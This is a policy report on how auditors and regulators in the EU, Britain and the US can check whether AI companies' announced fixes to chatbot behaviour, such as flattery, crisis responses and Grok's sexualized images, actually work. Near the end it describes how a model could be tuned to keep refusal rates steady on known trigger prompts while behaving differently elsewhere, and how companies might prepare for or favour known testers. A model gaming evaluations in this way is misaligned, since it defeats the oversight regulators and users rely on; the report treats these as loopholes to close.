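An auditor can publish version names, dates and failure rates for a behavioral fix without explaining how the company trained the model, which answers most of the companies' objection that auditors could reveal trade secrets. System prompts and filter rules are more sensitive, but the auditor can examine them without publishing them. Who decides what to redact is unresolved. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. One measure under discussion is to have lab employees watch the evaluators work. That could protect secrets, but it could also show the company which prompts to prepare for. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can't observe.

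Security is a good reason not to hand over weights, since a thief could run a stolen model without any safeguards. An auditor can check nearly every part of a fix without them, and can use them on the company's premises in the few cases where they matter. Goyal and colleagues note that people can also use ordinary API access to extract training data or copy a model's abilities, but companies already accept that risk from millions of customers.

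The cost objection is weak for a single large fix. Clinicians reading 6,200 flagged messages at two minutes each would need about 200 hours, and OpenAI's experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses for the October update. It is stronger when a company changes its model every few weeks. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least quarterly. That would also meet Adler's request for regular figures, but a small company might be unable to afford it.

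User privacy is the hardest objection to answer. Conversations about suicide or psychosis are among the most private records a company holds, and details of someone's life can identify them even without a name. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize material that is too sensitive to share, but a summary could leave out the words that made a reply harmful. Asking users for permission protects them better, but those who agree may differ from those who don't. It is also unclear how a company could get meaningful consent from someone in a psychotic crisis, and the 65% claim is partly about such people.

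## Who can require a company to show that a fix works?

A company can turn down an auditor, but regulators in the European Union, Britain and the United States can legally require it to hand over documents, and some can test products themselves. None of the laws discussed here makes a company publish proof whenever it announces a fix, so an authority first has to decide to investigate. Whether it can investigate depends mostly on the behavior. The powers are strongest for sexualized images of real people and for severe risks such as help with biological weapons, and weakest for flattery and bad advice.

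### Requests and evaluations under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules.

The Commission can start by requesting documents and information. A company that doesn't respond, or gives incomplete or misleading information, faces a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a large-scale ("systemic") risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

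Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand access to everything the company's own employees can reach, including the weights and the servers that host the model. It can also make the company switch off logs that would track the Commission's testers, so that the company would find it harder to prepare for their prompts.

When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This would count against the four evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, though it wouldn't automatically exclude them. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the measures it requested prove ineffective or the company breaks a binding commitment. That would be useful if a fix worked at first and then faded.

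Even so, the Commission probably couldn't use these powers to make OpenAI prove that its October 2025 update for users in distress worked. It can evaluate a model only to check compliance with the Act or to investigate systemic risks, and the Act has no general rule against flattery or poor answers to people in crisis. An evaluation of the model could also miss a fix made in the app's system prompt or filters.

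Amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deal with the second problem. With some exceptions, they make the AI Office solely responsible for supervising products that a company builds on its own model, which would include ChatGPT. The office can request information about these products, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines, but it still needs a rule that the product may have broken.

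The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers changes to a model more directly. Signatories promise to update their safety report if they have reason to think a change has materially undermined their case that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, which could come from further training or new tools. If the company made the change deliberately, it has to update the report before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it generally has to provide an updated report at least every six months.

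These reports go to the AI Office and focus on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation. A company that retrained a model to flatter less might have to check whether the retraining had affected those risks, but not whether flattery had decreased. Abraham and Bucknall also point out that such frameworks use words like "material" without clearly defining how much change counts.

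### The ban on sexualized images

New prohibitions in the EU's AI Act come closest to requiring proof of a behavioral fix. They began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, and cover AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of real people without their consent.

A company can break the rule without intending its product for this purpose. It does so if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the European Union's explanatory text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, including when users try foreseeable tricks. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or others report.

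A regulator could therefore ask xAI for evidence that Grok's safeguards work, and an outside test could help show that a failure is reproducible. But the explanatory text doesn't specify how large a reduction is sufficient or who should measure it. It guides interpretation of the law but isn't binding.

The ban also covers less than X promised to fix, so X could comply with it and still break its promise. It covers realistic images that expose intimate parts or show explicit sexual activity, but not other partly nude images. Reuters' reporters hadn't asked Grok for full nudity, so some or even most of the images they obtained may fall outside the ban.

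For images of children, the ban allows legitimate safety testing where national law provides a defense. The defense isn't automatic, so a tester would need to confirm before starting that it applies.

### The Digital Services Act case against X

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services create, take effective measures against those risks, and pay for annual independent audits. The European Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok on 26 January 2026. According to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026), the investigation also covers X's use of Grok to help decide which posts users see.

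The Commission could use this law to make X show whether its January curbs worked, because it can judge whether a platform's safeguards are effective, not merely whether they exist. It made a preliminary judgment of this kind on 3 December 2026, in a case about scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticized Meta's measures as ineffective and listed better ones, such as verifying advertisers. A final decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. But the Commission opened the case in April 2024, so even the preliminary finding took more than two and a half years. A chatbot company might replace its model many times in that period.

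In early December 2026, while the Grok case was still undecided, Vergnolle (2026) criticized X's risk reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. None of the three annual reports X had published assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item." Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have included it either way. If the Commission agrees, X will have to assess Grok's risks every year, which would give auditors a regular chance to check the curbs.

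The overlap between the two EU laws also complicates enforcement. When an AI system is built into a very large platform, regulators are supposed to start with the platform's risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act. They can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Without that agreement, the Commission might have to request the same Grok records twice.

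### What the law gives researchers

The Digital Services Act also gives researchers a right to platform data. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) explains that the right to publicly available data has applied since 2023, but the portal for requesting internal data opened only in October 2025. Platforms have delayed or refused some requests. The Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers enough access.

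Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested whether the data platforms provide matches what users see. They ran one automated account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election, and saved all of the more than 4,000 posts the platforms recommended. They then looked for the same posts through the platforms' official research tools.

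| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended posts that researchers could retrieve | About 75% | About 50% |
| Accompanying data fields that researchers could retrieve | 17% | 42% |

The Instagram result is out of date. About half the posts were missing because Meta excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers from full research access. Meta has since lowered the limit to 100, which would have excluded only 2.5% of the posts in the sample. The figures for data fields are rougher because the Instagram figure comes from a single post and the TikTok figure from a 2023 comparison. The missing fields seem to include content warnings and signs that a platform had detected AI-generated material.

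On TikTok, much of the loss came from posts that had disappeared. By the last check, on 4 March 2025, 23% of posts were no longer available, including 46% of political posts and 21% of the others. Researchers who collect data later therefore miss many posts that users could see, especially political ones.

The same bias could mislead someone checking the curbs on Grok's public posts. If X began deleting sexualized images faster, researchers would find fewer of them even if Grok still produced as many. Collecting posts as they appear, as Bekavac and Mayer did, would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't reveal images that Grok makes in private conversations.

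A researcher could request internal records instead, provided the research concerns systemic risks in the EU. The main difficulty, according to *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), is that platforms expect researchers to specify the data they want, but researchers don't know what data a platform holds. To confirm that Grok's curbs were rolled out, a researcher would have to request particular deployment logs without knowing whether X keeps them.

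### Britain's investigation of Grok

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026, opened an investigation on 12 January and sent legally binding requests for information the following week. According to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated), its researchers were also to test Grok on X in February and March 2026. Ofcom could then compare X's records with its own observations, which few outside testers can do.

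Ofcom has not yet ruled on the curbs. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, describes a continuing inquiry into whether X did enough to protect people from illegal content, but gives no results from the tests of Grok. If Ofcom finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The investigation did lead to a different fix. Ofcom found that some accounts could see age-restricted pornography on X without proving their age. X changed its system immediately after Ofcom raised the problem, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case without deciding whether X had broken the law. Ofcom says X now restricts the material consistently, but doesn't explain how it checked. A regulator's assurance is stronger evidence than a company's, but outsiders can't verify this one either.

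Ofcom also had much less power over Grok's private chats, where Reuters' reporters still obtained sexualized images, than over its public posts. The Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with one another or find through search. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Images from a one-to-one chat generally fall outside the Act unless they are pornographic, and then the main requirement is an age check.

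Britain's data-protection regulator can work around this gap. It is investigating X and xAI, including whether they had safeguards to stop people from using personal data to make harmful images. In February, City AM reported that Prime Minister Keir Starmer planned to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act.

X's agreement with Ofcom on another subject shows what a more checkable promise might look like. In May 2026, X accepted targets for handling reports of illegal hate and terror content and agreed to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year (Ofcom, 2026). According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, the first results showed that X was reviewing reports faster, but Ofcom still doubted how effectively it removed illegal content. A similar agreement for Grok could set a maximum failure rate on prompts that Ofcom chooses. Data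 on review speed alone would not be enough, since a company can review complaints quickly and still make the wrong decisions.

Announcing a fix can also protect a company from Ofcom's strongest measure, a court order that cuts off its payments or blocks its site. Griffiths, who heads Ofcom's online-safety work, explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee, *Online Safety Act* (2026), that Ofcom can seek such an order only while a violation continues. If a company says it has solved the problem, Ofcom therefore has to show that it hasn't. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom demand urgent interim action.

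Ofcom can already test everyday chatbot behavior for research. Its *Transparency notice* (2026) describes a study that uses accounts for fictional teenagers and adults to test ChatGPT, Grok and two other chatbots. Results are due shortly after the end of 2026. When Ofcom separately checks whether platforms comply with the law, its researchers may use accounts that companies can't trace to Ofcom. Using such accounts to test chatbots would address the risk that a company treats known testers better than other users.

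### American laws on frontier AI

Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful ("frontier") AI models. The table is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and a July 2026 summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
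| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

All three focus on severe risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Flattering users or mishandling conversations about suicide doesn't meet that definition, even if a chatbot does it to many people, because each case is a separate incident.

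SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. If a company falsely announced that its model no longer helped people build biological weapons, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The rule is too narrow to cover a false announcement that a chatbot now flattered users less.

The Illinois audits could eventually produce independent evidence about fixes for dangerous abilities. They are unlikely to cover everyday behavior, because the law resembles California's. An annual audit would also come too late for many fixes.

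### When a false claim of a fix is deceptive

Consumer-protection law can cover an AI model's everyday behavior because it concerns what a company tells its customers. Under federal law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could therefore ask what evidence a company had when it announced a fix, without first proving that the fix had failed.

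Precise claims are easier to challenge than vague ones. OpenAI's statement that undesired responses fell by 65 to 80% implies it had measurements to support the figure. Altman's statement that the company had been able to mitigate serious mental-health issues is vaguer, and a court might accept almost any improvement as support. Companies therefore have a reason to announce fixes in general terms, which would make outside checking harder.

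The state lawsuits against OpenAI will test how far this kind of law extends. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages.

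The suits concern ChatGPT's safety in general, but the company's announcements of fixes could become evidence. If the cases proceed, the states can demand internal test results and question employees under oath. The states could ask how many conversations are behind the 65% figure, what the rules were for judging them, and when the update reached users. The public might still learn little, because courts can seal confidential records and a settlement could end the cases before trial.

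No public settlement or order appears to require independent testing of a general-purpose chatbot. The FTC came fairly close in a case against DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer." The FTC alleged that the company hadn't tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order, from February 2025, forbids DoNotPay to make such claims without sufficient evidence. But the company can obtain that evidence itself, and the order applies to advertising rather than to the safety of the chatbot's answers.

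Regulators can also ask questions without accusing anyone. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children, but the order produced no independent test. That December, dozens of state attorneys general sent AI companies a nonbinding letter asking them to allow independent audits for flattery and the encouragement of delusions. A settlement in the OpenAI cases could make independent tests compulsory.

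### A duty to disclose changes

Abraham and Bucknall, who found that public records don't link safety tests to the models in use, propose that three kinds of change should automatically create a legal duty. The last column lists earlier OpenAI changes that would probably have qualified.

| Trigger | What would set it off | What the company would have to do | Likely example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation | The October 2025 retraining of GPT-5 Instant |
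| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the model's documentation | The March 2026 change to GPT-5.3 Instant's tone |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, router, tools, retrieval or computing budget | Record and disclose the change by a deadline | The April 2025 change to GPT-4o's system prompt |

The component trigger would be the most useful for establishing that a fix shipped. Existing EU guidance on when someone has substantially modified a model relies mainly on how much computing power was used for further training, so it barely covers a new system prompt or filter. The component trigger would cover these changes even if they had no measurable effect. It would also have covered OpenAI's cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time, which the company did not disclose at first.

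Outsiders would need results from the capability trigger to learn whether a fix worked. The company would still run the evaluation itself, and the trigger might apply only if the fix changed behavior on the chosen tests. Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative and leave open which behaviors should count.

They also acknowledge that companies could tune their models to the trigger tests. Suppose the law required a new evaluation whenever the refusal rate on 1,000 known prompts changed by five percentage points. A company could train its model to keep the rate steady on those prompts while it rose by 20 points on similar requests. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, would make this harder but not impossible. A company could also divide one large change into four, each just below the threshold. Regulators could prevent that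 by comparing each new version with the last one the company had fully evaluated.

Companies can't avoid the component trigger by tuning a model, because the duty depends on what they change, not on a score. But they could fail to report a change, so regulators would need access to deployment logs or outside monitoring to catch them.

The strongest objection is that the proposal could discourage good fixes. Because a successful correction changes behavior, it could require a full evaluation that a company could avoid by leaving the problem alone. Requiring an evaluation before release could also delay an urgent rollback like that of GPT-4o. The law could let companies release urgent corrections immediately and evaluate them within a few weeks. Abraham and Bucknall note that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes.

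They pair the triggers with a safe harbor for good-faith testers, like the one Brundage and colleagues recommend, but suggest it might cover only testers with no commercial purpose. That condition could exclude useful studies, such as one in which researchers who included employees of a rival chatbot company reran the Center for Countering Digital Hate's prompts. Requiring testers to disclose their financial interests instead would allow such studies and let readers judge the risk of bias.
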